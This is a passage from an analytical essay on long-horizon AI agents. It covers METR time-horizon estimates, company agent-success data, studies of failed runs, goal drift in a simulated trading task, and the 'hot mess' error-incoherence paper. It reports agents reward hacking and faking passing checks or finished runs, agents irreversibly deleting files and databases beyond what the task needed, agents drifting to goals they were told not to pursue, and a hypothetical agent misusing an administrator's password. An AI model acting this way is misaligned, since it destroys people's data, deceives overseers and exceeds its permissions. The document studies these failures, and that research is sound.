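The effect can hide a hazard that rises on every task. Suppose an agent works on equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, and each error makes further errors more likely on both. On the hard tasks, its chance of failing is 50% in the first hour, then 60%, 70% and 80% in the next three. On the easy tasks, the chances are 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Over the whole set, it completes 74% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks, 49% of three-hour tasks and 44% of four-hour tasks. The hazard calculated from these totals is 26% in the first hour, then 22%, 15% and 10%.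 It falls because, by the start of the fourth hour, 94% of the surviving attempts are on easy tasks.

Human working time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The small rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes would also flatten the success curve, so it probably explains part of the low k.

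The hazard could also fall within a run if agents recover well from their mistakes. A long programming task usually gives an agent more chances to run tests, notice a fault and repair it. Researchers cannot distinguish this explanation from a mixture of easy and hard tasks using METR's pass-or-fail results alone. They would need to know when and how each failed run went wrong.

Hamilton's result is therefore compatible with self-conditioning, but it counts against the stronger claim, which an optimist might like to make, that accumulating errors impose a sharp limit on agents. If they did, success should collapse on tasks much longer than an agent's horizon. In METR's suite, success declines more gently than even a constant hazard would predict, whatever the reason.

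### Longer horizons and weaker yardsticks

The horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, known as Time Horizon 1.1. The 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The longest horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

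The measured rate of progress depends partly on which tasks are used. METR had expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, removing some and correcting others, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty. As a result, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35% or more. This widened the measured gap between the models and made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. METR thought the new suite was better, but said it probably measured a slightly different mixture of difficulty.

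Estimates for long tasks are the least certain. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how much such weaknesses matter. METR's method ignores people who tried a task and failed, so it understates how much human work the task takes. Accounting for their attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

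The doubling time was far more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error that makes all tasks seem twice as long doubles every horizon but does not affect the rate of growth. However, an error that varied with task length would distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would seem shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this.

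By then the best models also failed few of METR's tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and others that it usually doesn't. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

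METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Press reports give a doubling time of 3.6 months, longer than the 89 days measured in January but still much shorter than the original seven months. Because METR changed the tasks again, the difference from January is weak evidence of a slowdown.

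Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement that a program cannot easily check, which makes them harder to train for. Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers.

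These results limit how far one can extend the trend to research as a whole, but they offer less support for the optimist reply. A model that designs a useless test has misjudged what is worth building, but it may still have planned and written the test competently. If anything, an agent with poor judgement and good technical skills fits the counter-claim.

### What agents achieve in real research work

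Two AI companies have published figures on how their own staff use agents. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) examined tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had stepped in at least once.

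When a person corrects an agent halfway through a task, the agent doesn't have to recover on its own. If it then succeeds, that is weak evidence about whether it would have broken down without help.

OpenAI's second post in the series, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimated how often agents complete tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, so length alone is a poor guide to whether an agent will fail. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

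If the hazard were constant, a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long, but the actual rate was 35%. A Weibull curve through the two October figures has a k of about 0.44, and one through the March figures about 0.47. Success at OpenAI therefore seems to decline with length even more gradually than in METR's suite. Two points are too few to establish a curve, and a mixture of easy and hard work would produce the same pattern, but the direction agrees with Hamilton's result.

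The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a much more sceptical conclusion from the companies' data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026). He estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own data would give because Naam adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He calculates that the horizons predicted by recent benchmark scores are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

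Naam's low figures and OpenAI's more encouraging ones are compatible. If the curve through the October results also holds for shorter tasks, OpenAI's agents have a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about ten minutes. When success declines slowly with length, a stricter threshold makes the horizon much shorter. Ambiguous requests also shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

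In the figures that OpenAI reported in November, agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length they could handle at those success rates therefore more than doubled in seven months. This is some evidence that the benchmark trend reflects progress in real work too, although a change in the kinds of tasks that researchers delegated could explain part of the improvement.

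### Units, thresholds and the choice of tasks

A good part of Naam's gap comes from a difference in whose time is measured. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, often one who has never seen the code before. Company figures are meant to reflect the people who do the work, and an expert who knows the system well may be much faster. Naam notes that estimates of this difference go as high as tenfold. At tenfold, 16 minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time would correspond to 160 minutes on METR's scale. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps would shrink to about 3-fold and 4-fold, or roughly two doublings, which METR's recent trend would cover in less than a year. The real difference is probably less than tenfold, so a substantial gap remains.

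The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are also uncertain. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For newer models, he uses a rule of thumb to convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, into time horizons, so the gap may partly reflect a fault in the conversion.

The choice of tasks can bias the companies' figures in either direction. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and if those were harder than the rest, the true success rate is lower than the reported one. But OpenAI also observed that its researchers were giving agents more ambitious work over time. If people give better agents harder tasks, success at a given length will rise more slowly than ability. A benchmark avoids this second problem by keeping its tasks fixed.

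*Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, argues that METR's benchmark shows little about AI progress because its tasks are too unrealistic and the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from ordinary work: software can score every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few are "punishing", meaning that a mistake does lasting damage. Lee adds that real goals often change during a project, and that people may disagree about whether a finished job was done well.

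Benchmarks with few chances for unrecoverable error make long runs look less likely to fail than they would be in work such as administering a live database. METR's tasks offer few such chances, so the optimist has a fair complaint about its curve. But unrecoverable errors also make breakdown more worrying, because the mistake that ends the task may also delete the database.

*The latest AI scaling graph*, from Marcus's newsletter, raises more basic objections to using human time as a measure of difficulty and to rating an AI system by the tasks it gets right half the time. The second objection is reasonable for most jobs, which need a much higher success rate. METR chose 50% because it is the easiest rate to estimate reliably, and the choice had little effect on the trend. In its original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days.

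A low success threshold also makes more sense for measuring risk than for measuring usefulness. A business needs an agent to succeed nearly every time, but someone worried about unforeseen conduct has to consider the few runs that keep working longest. If a company starts thousands of runs a day, a 5% success rate on very long tasks still produces many such runs. METR's 50% horizon may therefore be too strict for measuring risk.

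### What counts as a failure

A time horizon measures success at the assigned task and does not distinguish between ways of failing. A run counts as a failure whether the agent repeats the same command until its budget runs out or abandons the task and works skilfully for hours on something else. Two agents could therefore have identical horizons even if one breaks down in every failed run and the other never does.

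Successes can be just as hard to interpret. In the server case, a scoring program that checked only whether the disk had free space and the backup had run would pass both an agent that stayed within its permissions and one that used the administrator's password. A longer horizon could therefore mean that agents follow their instructions for longer, or that they have become better at reaching the required result without following them.

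Some agents exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem, for instance by finding the expected answer and copying it. This is called reward hacking, and it can inflate measured success rates. When METR revised its task suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that were easy to exploit in this way. Better agents may still find flaws that the designers missed.

METR estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026, in three ways that differed in how they scored the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours when those runs counted as failures, 71 hours under another scoring method, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a larger gap than the one between the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

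Both ways of scoring have some merit. A cheating run should count as a failure when the question is whether the model does what it is asked. But it should not count as a breakdown, because finding a weakness in a scoring system and using it without spoiling the result can take many well-chosen steps. Someone who looked only at the 11.3-hour figure, which comes from the strict scoring, would mistake a good deal of competent but uninstructed work for evidence that the agent had stopped functioning.

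## 2025 to 2026: what agents do when a long run goes wrong

Success rates do not show what happened during failed runs, so some researchers have read the records of those runs and classified the mistakes. Others have built simulations in which an agent's actions show which goal it is pursuing.

### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. They designed a long job made up of very simple sub-tasks to test long-term coherence (the ability to keep working sensibly over a long period) separately from other skills. The agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs, though some models held up much better than others.

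The optimist expects this pattern, since the agents could do each part of the job but could not keep doing it reliably. Backlund and Petersson also point out that running a vending machine involves acquiring capital and managing resources, skills that are useful for harmful projects too. An agent that cannot reliably run a vending machine would probably also struggle to run a long fraud.

Later versions are more demanding. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena several agents compete, each with its own machine. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark, notes that tests of simulated businesses score agents mainly by the money they make, and that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent failed. A poor balance could mean that the agent broke down and stopped ordering stock, or that it kept trading all year but at bad prices.

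### What kinds of error end long runs

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined 1,995 failed runs to find out why they failed. The failures came from a set of 3,132 runs in which GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 used websites, typed operating-system commands, queried databases or directed a pair of simulated robot arms. The researchers varied task length by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks into one.

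In all four settings, success dropped sharply beyond a certain length, which seems to conflict with the gentle decline in METR's data. The study's design probably explains part of the difference. For the web and operating-system tasks, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already completed, so its results on the shortest tasks were bound to look good. In the robot tasks, the agent had to write its whole plan before the simulation carried it out, so it couldn't see a dropped block and pick it up again. GPT-5-mini's success rate on these tasks fell from 93% on the shortest to 7% on the longest.

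A language model judge sorted the failures into seven categories. Planning errors, such as taking steps in the wrong order, were the most common, at 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Memory limitation, in which a run's history outgrows what the agent can keep or retrieve, accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's. Claude's failures more often came from trouble with its environment (32.5%), such as not noticing that a command had failed, or from misunderstanding its instructions (16.5%). Other runs failed because the agent made false assumptions or stopped applying an instruction that was still in its context.

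The last category, history error accumulation, is the closest to the optimist's first premise. It covers small early mistakes that distort later steps. The judge found it in only about one of the 1,282 failed operating-system runs and in none of the other types of run. But the reported shares add up to roughly 100%, so the judge apparently gave each run one main category. A bad plan that ruined the next ten steps would then count as a planning error, which makes the result weaker evidence against compounding errors than it seems.

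The judging also deserves some caution. Wang and his co-authors compared the judge with one human expert on 40 runs and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. The judge and the expert reached 0.84, which is high, but two human experts reached only 0.61 with each other. Forty runs are too few to test the rare categories. The paper is also inconsistent about its models, since one chart's caption names GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Planning errors are probably prominent, because they are the most common type for both models, but the exact percentages are less certain.

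An agent can also keep working competently after a planning error. In one of the paper's illustrative runs, an agent that should display a list of customers starts exporting it instead. That run fails even though the agent still functions, whereas in another failed run the agent breaks down and keeps trying to open the same dead web address.

### Following the mistakes step by step

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied individual steps in 2,518 runs. Most runs were tasks in a computer terminal, and the rest involved repairing software or analysing biological data. The terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps, the longest had 200, and all used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

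In this study, two human annotators read every run and decided where it first went wrong. They agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa 0.77) and on which step contained the first one (0.73). Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted 6,967 marked mistakes into a codebook of 88 categories, ten of which never occurred. A second model usually chose the same broad family of mistake (0.66) but often a different exact category (0.30), so Rahman and colleagues draw conclusions only about the broader groups.

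They also asked six leading models to find the first mistake without help, and none located it in more than a third of the failed software or terminal runs. This is a reason to be more sceptical of the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, in which the judge had to diagnose whole runs.

The published totals imply the following counts:

| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake marked | about 810 | 588 |
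| At least one mistake marked | 343 | about 780 |

Agents solved the task in about 30% of the runs in which annotators marked a mistake. In another 588 runs, the agents failed, but the annotators could not identify a single step as the turning point.

Mistakes came in clusters. In software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This supports the first premise, though a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce some of the clustering.

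These figures also show that most strings of wrong steps are short. If the chances stay the same throughout a run, a string lasts 1.7 steps on average in software tasks and 2.4 in terminal tasks. Agents usually go back to making locally sensible choices, but those choices may build on a file or a conclusion that is already wrong.

Inherited mistakes make up a growing share of all mistakes as a run goes on. The judge labelled 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as fresh, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. The total number of mistakes rose over the run, so agents did not necessarily make fewer fresh ones. Some of the inherited mistakes may come from self-conditioning, but a broken file would also cause later failures even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

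With no error message or other visible sign of trouble, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. In 38.5% of the runs with a marked mistake, they never acknowledged it. Within each type of task, noticing a mistake changed the chance of solving the task by no more than two percentage points.

Feedback from the environment seems to matter more. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes, yet solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained one. Terminal agents usually noticed their first mistakes but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. Rahman and his co-authors suggest that failing tests led the software agents to a fix even when their own reasoning missed the problem. But the tasks also differed in other ways. The researchers describe the recovery results as directional, and their preprint still contains placeholders for some of these analyses. If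 the explanation is right, better tests and error messages could make agents more reliable without a better model.

About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs were silent failures, meaning the last step looked correct although the agent had not solved the task. This figure includes runs in which annotators marked no mistake, which count as silent automatically. Without them, the share would be roughly 70%.

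### Drifting to another goal

A failed run shows where an agent went wrong, but not always what it was trying to do. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a 2025 conference paper, Arike, Donoway and colleagues designed a task that shows an agent's goal directly. Each agent managed a fictional firm's investments, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Shares that served one goal worked against the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

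The researchers measured drift by comparing the share of available money that the agent invested in line with its goal in two runs, one undisturbed and one under pressure. The drift score was the first share minus the second, so an agent that invested 80% of its money correctly when undisturbed but 60% under pressure scored 0.2. The maximum score was 1, and an agent that invested a larger share correctly under pressure scored 0.

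The pressure came from news reports about successful competitors and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, none of which directly told the agent to change its goal. After 30 simulated quarters, agents with a plain instruction to maximise profits had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93. Agents that had to minimise emissions had scores of 0.25 to 0.37. A stronger instruction to ignore the other goal reduced drift in every case.

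More capable models did not always do better. With the plain instruction to maximise profits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The ranking changed when the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no purchases against its original goal in any of 240 runs, though in the hardest version it failed to sell many of the shares it had bought earlier. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal.

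Failing to sell old shares was generally more common than buying the wrong new ones, so some of this drift could be seen as unfinished work. But the researchers also asked each agent to state its goal at the end, and the agents that drifted most were the ones that most often described a mixed or competing goal. GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of its runs, which suggests that for that model at least, the drift was more than an oversight.

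Arike and colleagues think the main cause of the drift is pattern-matching, in which a model continues the behaviour it sees in its record. This differs from self-conditioning in that the model continues with an earlier goal rather than repeating earlier errors. When the researchers erased the record of the temporary phase but left the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer increased with the length of that phase. Filling the same space with a repeated word caused much less drift than a real record did, so the amount of text alone did not explain the drift.

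In another test, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text. Drift scores rose with the number of random responses, but most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the test only suggestive. An agent that copies the random text cannot use its trading tools, and uninvested money counts as drift, so a high score could mean that the agent had broken down rather than adopted another goal.

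In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When given a very explicit instruction to maximise profits, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. This is a large improvement, but the models date from 2025 and the result may not hold for later ones.

The improvement often didn't hold when a newer model had to continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Reasoning models resisted it better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. In a longer test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal but didn't fully act on it, investing new money correctly without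 selling the old shares.

Unclear instructions explain some of these failures, but not all. GPT-5-mini did much better when explicitly told in the prompt that its budget included shares it already held. But when the researchers changed an agent's goal partway through a run by editing its original instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal, though it usually switched to the new one when extended reasoning was on. The handover to a newer model also had different effects in a simulated emergency department, so the trading results may not apply to other work.

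Goal drift is a problem for the optimist reply because the agent keeps working. It can still read prices, compare companies and buy shares, but it does so for a goal it was instructed not to pursue. Better reliability would not necessarily stop such an agent, and might help it pursue the wrong goal for longer. Menon and colleagues argue that a deceptive agent's inability to hold on to a goal over a long run currently limits the harm it can do, and that resistance to drift would remove this limit.

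The agents in these experiments took their goals from emails, an earlier instruction or another agent's record rather than inventing them. The results show that agents can drift and stay competent, but they are not evidence that a long run will produce a new goal without such a source.

### How much of this supports the optimist reply

None of these studies sorted its runs into recovery, harmless breakdown, damaging breakdown and coherent novelty. Their data allow only a rough comparison:

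| Outcome | Closest evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Tasks solved despite a marked mistake, in the study by Rahman and colleagues | 343 runs, about 30% of those with a marked mistake |
| Harmless breakdown | Failed runs in the same study | At most about 1,370 runs, including competent runs with a wrong result |
| Damaging breakdown | Actions that the same study's safety audit classed as unsafe | 65 actions, some in runs that solved the task |
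| Coherent novelty | Faked results in the same study and goal drift in the trading experiments | No count of runs for either |

The top two rows cover about 1,710 runs that contained a marked mistake or failed for some other reason. Agents failed in about 80% of these. That is the most the data can support the third premise, and the true figure is lower because agents can fail a task while still acting effectively.

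How much lower is hard to estimate. The last step looked correct in about 84% of failed software and terminal runs, so most of them did not end in an obvious collapse. But the annotators counted a step as wrong only if it committed the agent to something, so an agent that stalled by reading the same file fifty times would have made no labelled mistakes. The data are good evidence that agents often fail after going wrong, but much weaker evidence of how often they stop functioning.

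Tests that score only completion would leave out nearly all of this information, including whether an agent recovered from a mistake or never made one. They can also count fake successes as real. *The Horizon Gap* reports that a substantial share of apparent successes on SWE-bench, a widely used set of software repair tasks, reflect weak tests or answers that had leaked into the training data.

The trading simulation avoids part of this problem because each purchase serves either the instructed goal or a known alternative. This works only for goals the designers anticipated. An agent that spent the firm's money on something else would just get a high drift score. To find coherent novelty, researchers would need to record every important change an agent made and check which ones its instructions allowed, even in runs that completed the task.

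### Harm without a competent wrong goal

The safety audit gives some support to the fourth premise, that a broken-down agent does little harm. Even if each of the 65 unsafe actions had occurred in a different failed run, at least 95% of the failed runs would have contained none. However, the audit may have missed some unsafe actions, because a language model judged only those actions that a keyword search had picked out. Benchmarks also run in isolated test environments, where an agent usually has little of value to destroy.

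The unsafe actions found in the audit included 19 cases of overwritten files, 17 of deleted data and 13 of destroyed databases. Three-quarters of the unsafe actions were irreversible, and none was necessary for the task. Agents acknowledged the risk in only 3% of cases. Many of these actions came late in long runs, when an agent was running short of space and cleared files or freed other resources to keep going.

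One case closely resembles the hypothetical server example. An agent building a software project ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find, and completed the task. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. This case does not fit neatly into any of the four outcomes. The agent remained effective, so it had not broken down, but a single careless deletion is hardly organised conduct over many steps. The agent also didn't need a wrong goal to cause the loss, since it had permission to delete files and failed to check what they were.

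Between 3 and 14 runs in the study passed as solved despite an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two language models judged them. The usual step labels would have missed some of these cases. Annotators labelled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps because they were judging progress on the task, not side effects.

False reports can do harm even when the agent destroys nothing. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or faked a passing check, mostly in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic test. Faking a check takes some skill, but claiming an unfinished job is done takes almost none. A fabricated scientific result could mislead other researchers, who might build on it for years.

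If the agent in the server case doesn't free enough space for the backup to run but reports that everything went well, the firm may not find out until it needs the backup. If the agent instead repeated the same failed command all night, an employee would probably notice in the morning and fix the problem. The harm from a breakdown therefore depends largely on what the agent has permission to change and whether anyone checks its work.

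## 2023 to 2026: whether failures scatter or repeat the same wrong outcome

The record of one failed run doesn't show whether the agent would fail the same way again. If an agent deletes the wrong directory, its owner will want to know whether the next twenty runs would delete it too or each go wrong differently. Failures that repeat may point to a wrong goal, while failures that differ every time look more like accidents. Since 2023, some researchers have argued that the failures of advanced AI will mostly be accidents, and an optimist might cite their work as evidence that agents break down when they go off course.

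### The hot mess theory

In March 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google, proposed in an essay called *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He was responding to the familiar fear that a very intelligent AI with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it single-mindedly, even taking over the world as an intermediate step. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that such a system would have to be "supercoherent" as well as intelligent, meaning far more consistent in its behaviour than any person or institution. He doubted that the two go together because humans, apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, constantly undermine their own plans.

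Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 scientists he knew, with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities in all, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five participants then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both drew up a list and ranked intelligence.) He worded the coherence question in three ways: how well a single fixed objective could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. He did not tell the participants his hypothesis, shuffled the list for each of them and asked nobody to rank both qualities.

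In the averaged rankings, higher intelligence went with lower coherence among living creatures, among institutions and among machine learning models. Participants ranked the models as far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

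He also saw that the rankings might reflect the limits of the people doing the ranking. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but it does more things that humans can't interpret. A well-motivated action looks incoherent to someone who doesn't know the motive. The three versions of the question can also have different answers. A person with a dozen unrelated ambitions has no single objective, but may pursue each ambition without getting in the way of the others.

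Even if the rankings are right, an incoherent entity can still be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein's essay acknowledges this, suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 30, compared with 8 for an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80%. In 2026, a commenter raised the same objection in the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM's critique on LessWrong, observing that orcas would be much better off with nematodes as neighbours than with humans, even if nematodes are the more coherent species.

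### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein had restated his theory in a footnote in terms of bias and variance, two standard ways in which a prediction can be wrong. He later joined Anthropic and helped to turn the footnote into experiments. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

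Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers spread around their own average. The paper's main measure is error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

The researchers add up the variances across a set of questions and divide by the sum of the errors. The result ranges from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors cancel out on average.

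Suppose three models estimate a quantity, and each is always off by 0.5 in one direction or the other. Their squared errors are the same, but their scores are not:

| Errors in repeated attempts | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 equally often | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| +0.5 three times in four, otherwise −0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

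The third model strongly tends to err upwards, yet three-quarters of its error counts as variance. A model can therefore have a high score even if it makes the same mistake in most attempts.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations, and software repairs (SWE-bench). Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On SWE-bench, each model attempted each of 500 tasks 30 times, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per run.

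SWE-bench is the closest of these to the long runs in dispute, and its error-incoherence on any single test equals the pass rate. Each software test gives 1 if the agent's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test in a share p of the runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p.

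An agent that fails a test in all 30 runs therefore scores 0 on it, even if it wrote a different faulty program each time. An agent that passes in half of its runs and makes the same mistake in the other half scores 0.5. On SWE-bench, the measure captures whether the agent fails reliably but not whether its failed runs resemble one another.

Multiple-choice questions preserve more information because the researchers record which option the model picked, but error-incoherence can still be higher for a model that repeats one mistake than for a model whose mistakes scatter. On a four-option question scored with the Brier score, one of the paper's error measures, a model that picks the right option half the time and the same wrong option otherwise has an error-incoherence of 0.5. A model that never picks the right option and spreads its choices evenly over the three wrong ones has an error-incoherence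 of 0.33.

### The word "incoherence"

RobertM objected that this ratio has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence, and that the paper and its announcement post switched between the two meanings. A broken model that gives the same output to every question would count as perfectly coherent by this measure. A commenter added that the best strategy in many games is to vary one's moves at random, so an excellent player could count as highly incoherent.

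One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the word had caused a lot of confusion, and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author also listed kinds of coherence the study had not examined, including how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single transcript are closely related. Coherence within a transcript is much closer to what the optimist's third premise is about.

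The authors then revised both texts. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* had stated that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. The authors changed this to say that the models' failures become more incoherent, and called the measure "error-incoherence". In the blog post, they changed the claim that the results "are evidence" about future failures to "are a piece of evidence". In a longer reply, an author apologised for the original post, calling parts of it sloppy and admitting that the team had written it much more hastily than the paper.

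In the revision, Hägele and colleagues keep their central forecast that advanced AI will cause occasional industrial accidents and be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The original post also warned that incoherent AI isn't safe AI, because accidents can do serious harm. The revised list of implications replaces that warning with a paragraph on the limits of the method, and the loss is unhelpful to readers who might find the forecast comforting.

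### Longer attempts scatter more

The paper's most robust result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took on SWE-bench, for all the leading models and types of task tested. The researchers sorted questions by the average of these measures and divided them into equal groups. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same incoherence at each reasoning length, although the larger ones gave more correct answers.

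In one example of this scatter, the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a two-option question about being disconnected, and it switched between the options in almost every sample. The example isn't typical, because they chose it for having one of the highest variances in the data.

Sorting by length also sorts by difficulty, because models reason longer about harder questions. Another commenter on RobertM's critique thought this made the result obvious, since harder tasks produce more mistakes and nobody would expect a consistent wrong goal to grow with difficulty. Hägele and colleagues had already partly addressed this by comparing attempts at the same task. They split the attempts at each GPQA question by median reasoning length, and those at each SWE-bench task by median number of actions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer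 half.

Accuracy can stay level while error-incoherence rises. Suppose an agent's short runs always pass one test and always fail another. Its pass rate is 50% and its error-incoherence is 0. If its long runs pass each test half the time, the pass rate is still 50%, but error-incoherence is 0.5. The longer runs are no worse on average, but it is harder to predict which tests they will fail.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, accepts that answers vary more when the reasoning is longer but doubts that the experiment reveals anything about the models. On many questions, a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can make several plausible. The longer half of the attempts would then contain more varied answers because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered them. The causation could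 also run the other way, with a model reasoning for longer because it is undecided.

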